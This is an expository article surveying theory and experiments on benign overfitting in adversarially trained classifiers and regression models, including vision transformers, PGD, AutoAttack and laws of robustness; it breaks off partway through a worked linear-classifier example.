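# Benign overfitting in adversarial training, with attention to vision transformers

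## Overfitting, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Benign overfitting occurs when a machine learning model fits noisy training data almost perfectly, including the errors, and still makes nearly the best possible predictions on new data. Adversarial training trains a model to resist inputs that have been slightly altered to fool it. Research on both subjects developed around image classifiers, the neural networks that assign a picture to a class such as "cat" or "ship". Around 2020, theorists began to study the two together, asking whether a network trained on deliberately altered copies of noisy data until it fits them all can still do well on new inputs, including altered ones.

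### Why statisticians distrusted a perfect fit

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. Training adjusts it on a finite set of labelled examples, with the aim of making few errors on new examples from the same source. CIFAR-10, a dataset common in this literature, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. A model *interpolates* its training data when it labels every training example correctly, or when its training loss (the smooth penalty that training reduces) is close to zero.

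Classical statistics gives good reasons to avoid interpolation, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain to a philosophical audience in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Suppose the training algorithm picks its model from a limited class, such as all the straight lines that could separate two groups of points. With enough data, every model in that class has about the same error on the training set as on new data, so a low training error is good evidence of a low error on new data. A richer class can fit more patterns, but some of those patterns will be accidents of the sample. The usual advice was to accept a worse fit to get a simpler model. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) quotes as typical one textbook's warning that interpolating fits are "unlikely to predict future data well at all".

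Deep networks did not follow this pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained a network of about 1.65 million parameters on them. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network again reached 100% in training but classified 85.75% of the test images correctly, even without random cropping or weight decay, the two regularisers the paper compared. The network was therefore able to memorise the whole training set, but still learned something that generalised. When only a fraction of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with that fraction. Fitting the noise reduced test accuracy, but did not cause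 the collapse that textbooks would suggest.

Classical bounds cannot account for benign overfitting because they work by showing that the gap between training error and true error is small. Let $q$ be the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero because the data are noisy. An interpolating classifier has a training error of zero and a true error of at least $q$, so the gap is at least $q$ however much data one collects. Sterkenburg and colleagues also describe *double descent*, in which test error falls as the model class grows, rises as the class nears the size at which a perfect fit first becomes possible, and then falls again.

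### What makes overfitting benign

The term "benign overfitting" comes from Bartlett and colleagues, who studied it in the simplest setting they could find, linear regression with more parameters than examples. Many parameter vectors then fit the data exactly. They took the shortest one, $\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}y$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists the observed outcomes. All the noise in $y$ has to go somewhere in $\hat\theta$, and how much harm it does depends on the directions it ends up in. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the data along their principal directions. Up to constants, the noise adds to the prediction error an amount proportional to

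$$\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\cdots},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $k^*$ counts the few directions in which the data vary strongly, and $R_{k^*}$ measures how many directions of low variance remain. If a million such directions have equal variance, $R_{k^*}$ is a million, and with 1,000 examples the second term is 0.001. The noise spreads thinly over directions in which new data hardly move, so it hardly disturbs predictions. With only as many directions as examples, all of equal variance, there is no room to hide it, and the damage does not shrink as data accumulate. This picture already hints at trouble for robustness, since an attacker may push an input in directions that ordinary data seldom take.

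For classifiers, Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, give a definition with three conditions:

1. The trained classifier fits the noisy training data perfectly.
2. No classifier of the kind under study can get near zero error on new data.
3. The trained classifier's error on new data is nevertheless close to the best achievable.

The definition requires that zero test error be impossible, because otherwise it would include any model that does well on an easy problem. Suppose that 10% of the training and test labels are wrong at random. Even a classifier that always predicts the true label would then have a test error of 10%. Overfitting is benign here if the trained model fits all the wrong training labels and still has a test error only a little above 10%.

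Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer the term "benign interpolation" to "benign overfitting", because "overfitting" already implies bad predictions. Most work on adversarial training still uses the older term.

### Wrong labels and noisy inputs

"Noisy data" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. One is *label noise*, where some training examples have the wrong label, such as a cat labeled as a dog. The noise rate, $\beta$, is the fraction of examples that are mislabeled. In the simplest model, each label flips independently with probability $\beta$, although Wang and colleagues also allow flips that depend on one another. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) uses the same noise model.

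*Input noise* means that parts of the input have no bearing on the label, as with the grass behind a dog. Here every label may be correct. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, work with input noise alone: one patch of each artificial image carries a class vector $\mu$, the other patches are random, and no label is ever wrong. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how far the informative part stands out,

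$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt d},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level per coordinate and $d$ the dimension, so that $\sigma\sqrt d$ is roughly the length of a noise vector.

With input noise alone, a classifier that used only the informative patch would make no mistakes, so this setting does not meet Wang and colleagues' requirement that zero error be unreachable. "Benign overfitting" here has a weaker meaning, that a network large enough to memorise the random patches reaches almost zero training loss but still relies on the signal enough to classify new inputs well. This is a meaningful result about learning, but it does not establish what happens when labels are wrong.

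### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The changes can be too small for a person to notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A simple one-step attack reduced the network's accuracy to 6.4%.

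To make "slightly" precise, we fix a *perturbation budget* $\tau$, the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm to measure it. The two most common norms are $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the attacker can alter every pixel by up to $\tau$. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many. The permitted inputs form a ball around the original image, which is round for $\ell_2$ and a cube for $\ell_\infty$.

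The same numerical budget allows different perturbations in the two norms. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, common choices are $8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. An image has 3,072 coordinates, and changing each of them by $8/255$ gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget. What the budget applies to also matters. Wang and colleagues give the attacker one budget for the whole input, while Zhang, Ding and colleagues give a separate one for each patch. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful, since, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

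With the budget fixed, there are two error rates to keep track of. For a classifier $f$ and a random new example $(x,y)$,

$$\text{clean test error} = P\big[f(x)\neq y\big],$$

$$\text{robust test error} = P\big[\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\tau \text{ has } f(x')\neq y\big].$$

The robust error is never smaller than the error on clean inputs, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. Theory papers differ on which label $y$ stands for. Chen and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, measure error against noisy test labels, so the best possible error is about $\beta$. Others use the true labels, so the best possible error can be zero.

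### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training lowers the *robust training loss*, the average after the attacker has perturbed each example in the worst permitted way:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\; \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\tau} L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big).$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. If training drives this quantity to zero, the network assigns each training example's label to every point in the ball around that example, which is a much stronger condition than fitting the examples themselves.

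For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big),$$

in which $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, using seven steps of size 2. Take one pixel with the value 100, which the attacker may move anywhere between 92 and 108. The attack starts from a random point in that range, say 97. The algorithm computes whether raising or lowering this pixel would increase the loss, does the same for every other pixel, and moves each of them by 2 in the harmful direction. If that direction is upwards every time, the pixel goes to 99, 101 and so on up to 107. The next step would take it to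 109, and the projection stops it at 108, where it stays.

After attacking the images, the algorithm computes how the loss on the perturbed images depends on the weights, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with new images. Each update treats the perturbations as fixed, although an attacker could change them in response to the new weights. Danskin's theorem shows that the update still works if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum, because a small step against the gradient at the worst perturbation then reduces the worst-case loss. Real networks satisfy neither condition, so the case for the method rests on the observation that the robust training loss falls in practice.

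Adversarial training greatly improves robustness but also substantially lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training it reached 87.3%, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every input. Later experiments on images also found *robust overfitting*, in which the robust test error rises while the robust training loss keeps falling.

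Most theorems about adversarial training don't account for how hard it is to compute the attack. Wang et al. and Zhang, Ding et al., for example, analyse algorithms in which the attacker finds the exact worst-case perturbation at every step.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust test error depends on whether any successful perturbation exists, but an experimenter can count only the ones an attack finds, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size, which can leave the attack stuck at a poor solution, and to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow even though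 adversarial examples may lie close by. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant can therefore defeat the attack without changing any of the network's decisions.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's logits are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's classification, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

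Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, excluding defences that involve randomness, and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case. Thirteen models lost more than 10 percentage points, and eight of those lost more than 30. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, whereas another defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. A model that withstands AutoAttack's four attacks may still be vulnerable to another. But a claim of benign overfitting under attack needs at least this much testing, because the low robust error may otherwise only reflect a weak attack.

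### How the two kinds of network process an image

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and records the sum in a new grid. The same weights apply at every position, so when an object moves, the filter's response moves with it. Later layers do the same to the grids from earlier layers, and pooling steps between them keep only the largest value in each small block, so that later filters cover more of the image. CNNs are thus built on the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is a typical small CNN, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, a pooling step after each, and a fully connected final stage.

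A vision transformer (ViT) builds in much less. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), who introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into $M$ square patches. An image 512 pixels square gives 1,024 patches of 16 by 16. The network turns each patch into a vector, or *token*, by a linear map and adds a learned vector that marks its position. It also adds one extra token, whose final state supplies the classification. The tokens then pass through layers of *attention*, in which each token takes in information from all the others, however far apart they are in the picture. For tokens $x_1,\dots,x_M$, the weight that token $l$ gives to token $m$ is

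$$a_{lm} = \frac{\exp\!\big(x_l^\top W_Q W_K^\top x_m\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^M \exp\!\big(x_l^\top W_Q W_K^\top x_j\big)},$$

and the layer replaces $x_l$ with the mixture $\sum_m a_{lm} W_V^\top x_m$. Training sets the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. This formula, the softmax, makes the attention weights non-negative and lets them sum to one. If all the scores inside the exponentials are equal, every token receives the weight $1/M$ and attention is a plain average. If one score exceeds another by 2, its token gets about 7.4 times the weight, so modest changes in the scores can redirect the mixture. The network in the vision transformer theorem of Zhang and colleagues is a single layer of this kind, with the outputs averaged over the tokens and multiplied by a fixed vector. It lacks the stacked layers of a real vision transformer.

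### A wrong label on a whole ball

Wrong labels occur in real datasets. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) inspected the training images that adversarially trained networks had failed to fit, and found mislabelled images among them in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks had also failed to fit some unusual images whose labels were correct.

A network that fits mislabelled training points loses robustness near them. If a training image of a dog is labelled "cat", an ordinary interpolating classifier needs to predict "cat" only at that exact point and could be right everywhere else. An attacker can still fool it by moving any new dog image within distance $\tau$ onto that point. To fit the same label under adversarial training, the network must predict "cat" throughout a ball of radius $\tau$, so an attack can succeed on any new dog image within $2\tau$.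 If a correctly labelled training dog also lies within $2\tau$ of the mislabelled one, the two balls overlap and no classifier can fit both.

A classifier that fits a wrongly labelled sample is vulnerable to attack at inputs near that sample, so the harm depends on how many new inputs fall that close. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved that once the samples are dense enough, any classifier that fits label noise is open to attack on a substantial share of inputs. They also proved that in high dimension the samples can lie so far apart that some classifier fits every wrong label and still has a robust error close to zero. But they constructed that classifier by hand, so their proof doesn't show whether adversarial training finds a similar one or whether each wrong label makes a much wider region vulnerable.

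## How ordinary training on noisy data creates adversarial vulnerability

A network that fits wrong labels during ordinary training is vulnerable to attack near each mislabelled example. Sanyal and colleagues proved that, with enough data, fitting wrong labels can make nearly all inputs vulnerable.

### Wrong labels within reach of new inputs

Suppose that $K$ balls of radius $\tau/2$ together contain at least a share $c_1$ of all inputs, that each ball contains at least a share $c_2/K$, and that all the inputs in a ball have the same true class. Each training label flips with probability $\beta$. If the number of examples satisfies

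$$n \ge \frac{K}{\beta c_2}\log\frac{K}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier that fits all the training labels has a robust test error of at least $c_1$, measured against the true labels, when the attacker's budget is $\tau$.

With this many examples, the chance that a given ball contains no mislabelled example is at most $\delta/K$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every ball contains at least one. Any new input in a ball is within $\tau$ of that ball's mislabelled example, so an attacker can cause an error by moving the input onto it. For example, with 100 balls that each hold 1% of the data, a flip rate of 10% and $\delta = 0.01$, about 9,200 examples are enough. With probability at least 99%, every interpolating classifier then has a robust error of 100%, even if its clean error is close to zero.

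The theorem makes no assumption about the network or the training algorithm, but it requires dense data. Covering the space of photographs with balls whose radii match the usual perturbation budgets could take far more balls than any dataset has images, in which case the theorem would not apply. Sanyal and colleagues also acknowledge that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised label noise alone would make them.

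The first test of the idea used an artificial problem. A fully connected network was trained on 4,000 images made by adding random pixel noise to one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, with a fraction of the labels flipped. When the noise was weak, the images of each class were almost identical, so the network could not fit the flipped labels, and its clean and robust errors both stayed low. With stronger noise, the images differed enough for the network to fit every label. Over a range of flip rates, its clean error then stayed near zero while its error under a 400-step PGD attack rose sharply. PGD is sufficient for this test because a successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable.

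In a two-dimensional projection of the network's internal features, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images. Far fewer attacks succeeded after 20 iterations, when the network had learned only the correctly labelled images, than after 160, when it had also fitted the mislabelled ones. As label noise increased on the full MNIST dataset, a convolutional network's robust error rose much faster than its clean error.

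Adversarial training reduced the memorisation of random labels but did not end it. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, and an ordinarily trained network fitted all of them. A network trained adversarially with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. If the training set had its usual 60,000 images, about 8,100 of the random labels were wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the wrong labels on unperturbed images.

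The loss of robustness also depends on the type of label noise and the choice of model. In experiments by Paleka and Sanyal, naturally occurring label errors damaged robustness less than uniformly random label noise did. Sanyal and colleagues constructed a dataset on a line where models based on the binary digits of the nearest whole number cannot fit the wrong labels and learn the true pattern with no robust error. Models made of unions of intervals can fit every wrong label and still have no clean error, but their robust error is then at least 10%.

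### The cost of noise in linear regression

In regression, the noise affects numerical outcomes instead of class labels, and its effect on robustness is easier to calculate. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) analyzes the minimum-norm estimator $\hat\theta$, which Bartlett and colleagues had shown to overfit benignly. The outcome is $y = x^\top\theta$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$ (in this section $\sigma^2$ refers to the outcomes, not the inputs). The standard risk is the mean squared difference between the prediction $x^\top\hat\theta$ and the noiseless outcome $x^\top\theta$. For the adversarial risk, an attacker first moves $x$ by up to $\tau$ in the $\ell_2$ norm.

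The best attack on a linear model is to move along $\hat\theta$ or directly against it, which changes the prediction by $\tau\|\hat\theta\|$. The squared error at $x$ therefore becomes

$$\big(|x^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)| + \tau\|\hat\theta\|\big)^2.$$

Expanding the square and dropping the cross term, which is never negative, gives a lower bound:

$$\text{adversarial risk} \;\ge\; \tau^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|^2 + \text{standard risk}.$$

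The adversarial risk is also at most twice the right-hand side. Whether the model is robust thus depends mainly on the length of $\hat\theta$, which the standard risk barely registers when the extra length lies in directions of low variance. Hao and Zhang proved that the noise adds to $\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|^2$ at least a constant times

$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{\lambda_{k^*+1}+\lambda_{k^*+2}+\cdots},$$

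where the denominator is the total variance of the inputs in the weak "tail" directions.

Suppose there are $n = 1{,}000$ examples, the noise variance is 0.1, and there are a million tail directions with a variance of one millionth each. The total tail variance is 1, so the tail part of every training input has length close to 1. The tail parts of any two inputs are almost perpendicular. To fit the noise $\varepsilon_i$ in example $i$, the estimator adds roughly $\varepsilon_i x_i$ to its parameters. Together, these additions have a squared length of about $1{,}000 \times 0.1 = 100$.

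The fitted noise has length 10, and a new input has a variance of one millionth in any tail direction, so the noise adds about $10^2 \times 10^{-6} = 0.0001$ to the standard risk. An attacker with $\tau = 0.1$ moves the input that distance along the fitted noise. This changes the prediction by about 1 and adds about 1 to the squared error, 10,000 times what the noise adds on clean inputs. The move is only a tenth of the length of a typical input, but it equals 100 standard deviations of the data in that direction.

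Hao and Zhang's first theorem gives the general result. It assumes the conditions for benign overfitting and a noise variance much larger than the tail variance divided by $n$ (in the example, 0.1 against 0.001). As $n$ grows, the standard risk goes to zero while the adversarial risk divided by $\tau^2$ goes to infinity. The noise condition is mild because, if the signal keeps a fixed size in a few strong directions, benign overfitting forces the tail variance divided by $n$ towards zero, so any constant level of noise satisfies the condition.

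Without noise, the minimum-norm estimator is the projection of the true parameter vector onto the space spanned by the training inputs. A projection cannot lengthen a vector, so $\|\hat\theta\|\le\|\theta\|$ and the adversarial risk stays bounded. Hao and Zhang conclude that adversarial risk explodes because the estimator fits noise.

### Can regularisation remove the damage?

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\rho\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss, which shortens the parameter vector but worsens the fit. Hao and Zhang proved that, under further conditions, no choice of $\rho$ gives both a standard risk that falls as fast as the interpolator's and a bounded adversarial risk. The conditions are that the variances of the data and the size of the signal decline slowly from one direction to the next, and that the noise is not too large relative to the signal.

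The theorem is about rates, so a ridge estimator's standard risk can still go to zero, only more slowly. The theorem also leaves out cases where regularisation works very well. Suppose we add to the example above one strong direction with variance 1, which carries the whole signal with a coefficient of 1. With $\rho = 0.009$, ridge regression shrinks the fitted noise about tenfold but the signal's coefficient by only 1%. The risk added by attacking the fitted noise falls from about 1 to 0.01. The standard risk is about 0.0002 with or without the penalty, because the penalty replaces a small error from the noise with a small error in the signal.

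Hao and Zhang recognise this exception. When the signal sits in a few strong directions, a model can ignore the rest and be both accurate and robust, although in practice one may not know which directions to keep. Whether this works on real data therefore depends on how far the useful signal extends into low-variance directions.

### From linear models to wide networks

Hao and Zhang extended their result to two-layer networks in the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) regime, where a network is so wide that its weights hardly move during training and it behaves like a linear model in a fixed set of features. They assumed that there are more input dimensions than examples and that the width is much larger than the square of the input dimension. When such a network is trained to convergence on noisy outcomes, its standard risk again approaches zero while its adversarial risk grows without bound.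 The proof replaces the network's kernel, its measure of similarity between inputs, with an almost linear one. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) therefore object, in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, that the assumptions effectively turn the network back into a linear model.

A different estimator might fit the same data and be robust. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, addressed this possibility by asking how well the best interpolating method of any kind can do. They assumed inputs spread fairly evenly over a cube of fixed dimension $d$, Gaussian noise, and a true function with smoothness $s$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has). Without the requirement to interpolate, the best achievable worst-case adversarial risk is of order

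$$\tau^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

The first term reflects how much the true function itself can change within the budget, and the second is the usual cost of learning from $n$ examples. Interpolation adds a third term, which depends on $n\tau^d$, roughly the number of training examples within the attacker's reach:

| Training examples within reach | Adversarial risk of the best interpolator |
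|---|---|
| $n\tau^d$ goes to zero | an extra term of order $n\tau^d$ |
| $n\tau^d$ stays above a constant | does not go to zero |
| $n\tau^d$ exceeds a constant times $\log n$ | grows like $\log(n\tau^d)$ |

The logarithm arises because the attacker can choose the training example with the largest noise within reach. In a unit square, a circle of radius 0.05 contains about 8 of 1,000 evenly spread examples, and the largest noise among them is typically about 1.7 standard deviations. With 100,000 examples, the circle contains about 785, and the largest noise is typically about 3.3 standard deviations. More data therefore makes an interpolator less robust, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". A method that is allowed to miss each outcome by a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$ avoids this loss of robustness entirely.

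Interpolating noisy training data need not increase error on clean inputs. A model can match the best smooth estimate everywhere except at the training points, where it takes the noisy observed outcomes. A new clean input almost never coincides exactly with a training point, but an attacker can move an input onto one.

Peng and Yang conclude that networks which fit their training data cannot be optimally robust, whatever their architecture. This follows within their setting, which is far from image classification. Their critical perturbation budget is of order $n^{-1/d}$, which for 1,000 examples is 0.03 in two dimensions and 0.998 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The constants also depend on $d$, so the second figure is only indicative, but it suggests that the perturbation budgets ordinarily used for images are well below the level at which the risk must explode.

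Their experiments also support this. They trained a network with three hidden layers on a dataset of cars to predict fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the median clean error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The error under attack rose less steeply when the network used all seven predictors.

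Hou and colleagues then studied deep networks in the NTK regime, again in fixed dimension. If the true function is smooth enough ($s > d/2$) and training stops at the right time, the network reaches the best possible adversarial rate. If training continues beyond a time of order $n^{1+6/d}$ and the number of examples within reach grows, the adversarial risk is at least a constant times $\sigma^2\log(n\tau^d)$. This result is for ordinary training, but very long adversarial training of wide networks can also destroy robustness.

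An ordinary NTK interpolant in fixed dimension may also predict clean inputs poorly, in which case its overfitting is not benign. Hou and colleagues therefore examined a modified kernel with a narrow spike at each training point. This kernel does overfit benignly on clean inputs, but they proved that its adversarial risk diverges too. In their simulations, the adversarial risk fell and then rose during training. It rose sharply with one-dimensional inputs, but levelled off with five-dimensional inputs and on a medical dataset.

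### Interpolation can hurt even without noise

Fitting the training data perfectly can make a model less robust even when the data contain no noise. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) show this in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* for linear regression with exact outcomes and Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions. The dimension $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow together at a fixed ratio. The attacker may only move inputs perpendicular to the true parameter vector, so an attack never changes the correct answer. In this setting, some ridge penalty gives a lower robust risk than interpolation.

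This is compatible with Hao and Zhang's remark that a noiseless interpolator is always robust, because the two papers use "robust" differently. Hao and Zhang mean that the adversarial risk does not explode, which is still true here because the noiseless estimator is a projection of the true vector and so cannot be longer than it. Donhauser and colleagues ask whether another estimator would do better.

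When there are too few examples to identify the true vector, the interpolator recovers only part of it and adds an error in perpendicular directions. The missing part and the perpendicular error count equally on clean inputs, but an attacker can exploit only the perpendicular error. A ridge penalty reduces the perpendicular error faster than it increases the missing part, so a little regularisation lowers error under attack even where it would slightly raise error on clean inputs.

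For $d = 2n$, a true vector of length 1 and a budget of 0.4, their formula gives a robust risk of about 0.77 for the interpolator and about 0.75 for the best ridge estimator. For $d = 8n$, the interpolator's robust risk is about 1.09, worse than the 1.0 from always predicting zero. But the interpolator's clean risk, $1 - n/d$, is also high, at 0.5 and 0.875 in these two cases. The overfitting is therefore not benign even on clean inputs, whereas Hao and Zhang describe a model that is nearly perfect on clean inputs and fails badly under attack.

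Donhauser and colleagues found a similar benefit from stopping early when they trained small networks to distinguish 1s from 3s in a cleaned version of MNIST. Networks trained without label noise can also be vulnerable for reasons unrelated to interpolation. In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) found trade-offs between accuracy and robustness even when two-layer networks had unlimited data, so that label noise could have no effect. Networks whose weights barely change during training can also retain the sensitivity of their random starting weights.

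### Do more parameters make interpolation safer?

These results sit awkwardly with a well-known argument that robust networks need to be very large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the *Lipschitz constant* of a function, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. For a linear model this is just $\|\hat\theta\|$. They considered models with $p$ parameters and inputs of length about 1 in $d$ dimensions. If the average squared training error lies below the noise variance $\sigma^2$ by an amount $\epsilon$, then up to logarithmic factors

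$$\text{Lipschitz constant} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$.

The theorem assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that the inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, meaning that any smooth function of a random input stays close to its average, as it does for high-dimensional Gaussian data. Suppose the labels are random values of $+1$ and $-1$, and take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. Isoperimetry prevents the function from taking both values often, so it fits any one example of the rarer value with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, and all the examples with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions. One of them is likely to fit all the examples only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$,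 which rearranges to the bound above.

Later work has extended the law. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, but its corresponding bound for arbitrary bounded inputs is only of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor of $d$ under the root. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) recovers the original rate for a broader class of inputs, as long as the number of parameters is not too large relative to $n$.

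Bubeck and Sellke also roughly estimated that a robust ImageNet classifier would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. They speculated that robust ImageNet models might not yet exist simply because the networks were too small. Hao and Zhang present their result as refuting the idea that overparameterisation with benign overfitting would help robustness.

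The theorems do not conflict. In linear regression $p = d$, so the bound for a perfect fit is of order $\sigma\sqrt n$ regardless of dimension. In the worked example this is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 1{,}000} = 10$, the length of the fitted noise. The linear interpolator is exactly as fragile as the law requires, and it can never have the $nd$ parameters needed to avoid this fragility. Hao and Zhang's networks have far more than $nd$ parameters, yet their adversarial risk still becomes very large. A large parameter count is therefore not sufficient for robustness, and Bubeck and Sellke never claimed to have proved that it was.

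Bubeck and Sellke prove that a smooth interpolator exists. Random inputs in high dimension lie far apart, so a function with about $nd$ parameters can have a smooth bump of the right height at each training example. But a typical new input lies outside all the bumps, so the function returns zero there and gives no useful prediction. Bubeck and Sellke leave open how smooth interpolation relates to accuracy on new data.

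The solution training reaches also depends on the model's details. Peter reports that Bombari and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of simplified network in high dimension. Networks with fixed random features remained sensitive to small input changes no matter how large they were, while certain NTK models became robust once they had about $nd$ parameters. Their sensitivity measure and activation functions differ from Hao and Zhang's, so the two NTK results can both be true.

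Bubeck and Sellke's law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level, and they point out that stopping training at that level would avoid the need for a very large network. Hou and colleagues' early-stopped networks also gain robustness by not interpolating the data. Adversarial training instead changes which interpolator the algorithm finds. This can be enough to keep overfitting benign for linear classifiers, where only the sign of the prediction has to match the label.

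## Linear classifiers that fit wrong labels and stay robust

A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so to fit a wrong label it only has to place that example on the wrong side of a flat boundary. Chen and colleagues (posted 2021, published 2023) proved that adversarial training in high dimension can fit every wrong label while the robust test error stays close to the label noise rate $\beta$, the lowest possible value.

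### The data and the attack

Each example has a true label $\tilde y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and an input

$$x = \tilde y\,\mu + \xi.$$

The two classes form clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, so the vector $\mu$ carries the class information. The input noise $\xi$ has independent coordinates with mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. If each coordinate has variance 1, $\xi$ has length about $\sqrt d$, usually far more than $\|\mu\|$. There is also label noise, with the observed label $y$ differing from $\tilde y$ with probability at most $\beta$.

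Training uses the exponential loss $\exp(-y\,\theta^\top x)$. The attacker adds a vector $u$ with $\|u\|_p\le\tau$ and wants to make $y\,\theta^\top u$ as negative as possible. By Hölder's inequality the lowest reachable value is $-\tau\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, so the loss after the worst attack is

$$\exp\!\big(-y\,\theta^\top x + \tau\|\theta\|_q\big).$$

The best $\ell_2$ attack ($p=q=2$) moves the input straight towards the decision boundary. The best $\ell_\infty$ attack ($q=1$) shifts every coordinate by $\tau$ in whichever direction reduces the margin, for a total reduction of $\tau\sum_j|\theta_j|$. No approximate attack such as PGD is needed, which is the main reason linear classifiers are easier to analyse than networks.

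### An example with fifty training points

A small calculation, which is an illustration and not Chen and colleagues' own, explains why fitting wrong labels can do so little harm. Take 50 training examples, five of them mislabelled, in $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions, with standard Gaussian noise and $\|\mu\| = 10$. The averaging classifier is

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{50} y_i x_i .$$

Chen and colleagues show in their appendix that the first step of adversarial training from $\theta=0$ also produces this, up to scale, because an attack cannot change the output of a classifier whose weights are all zero.

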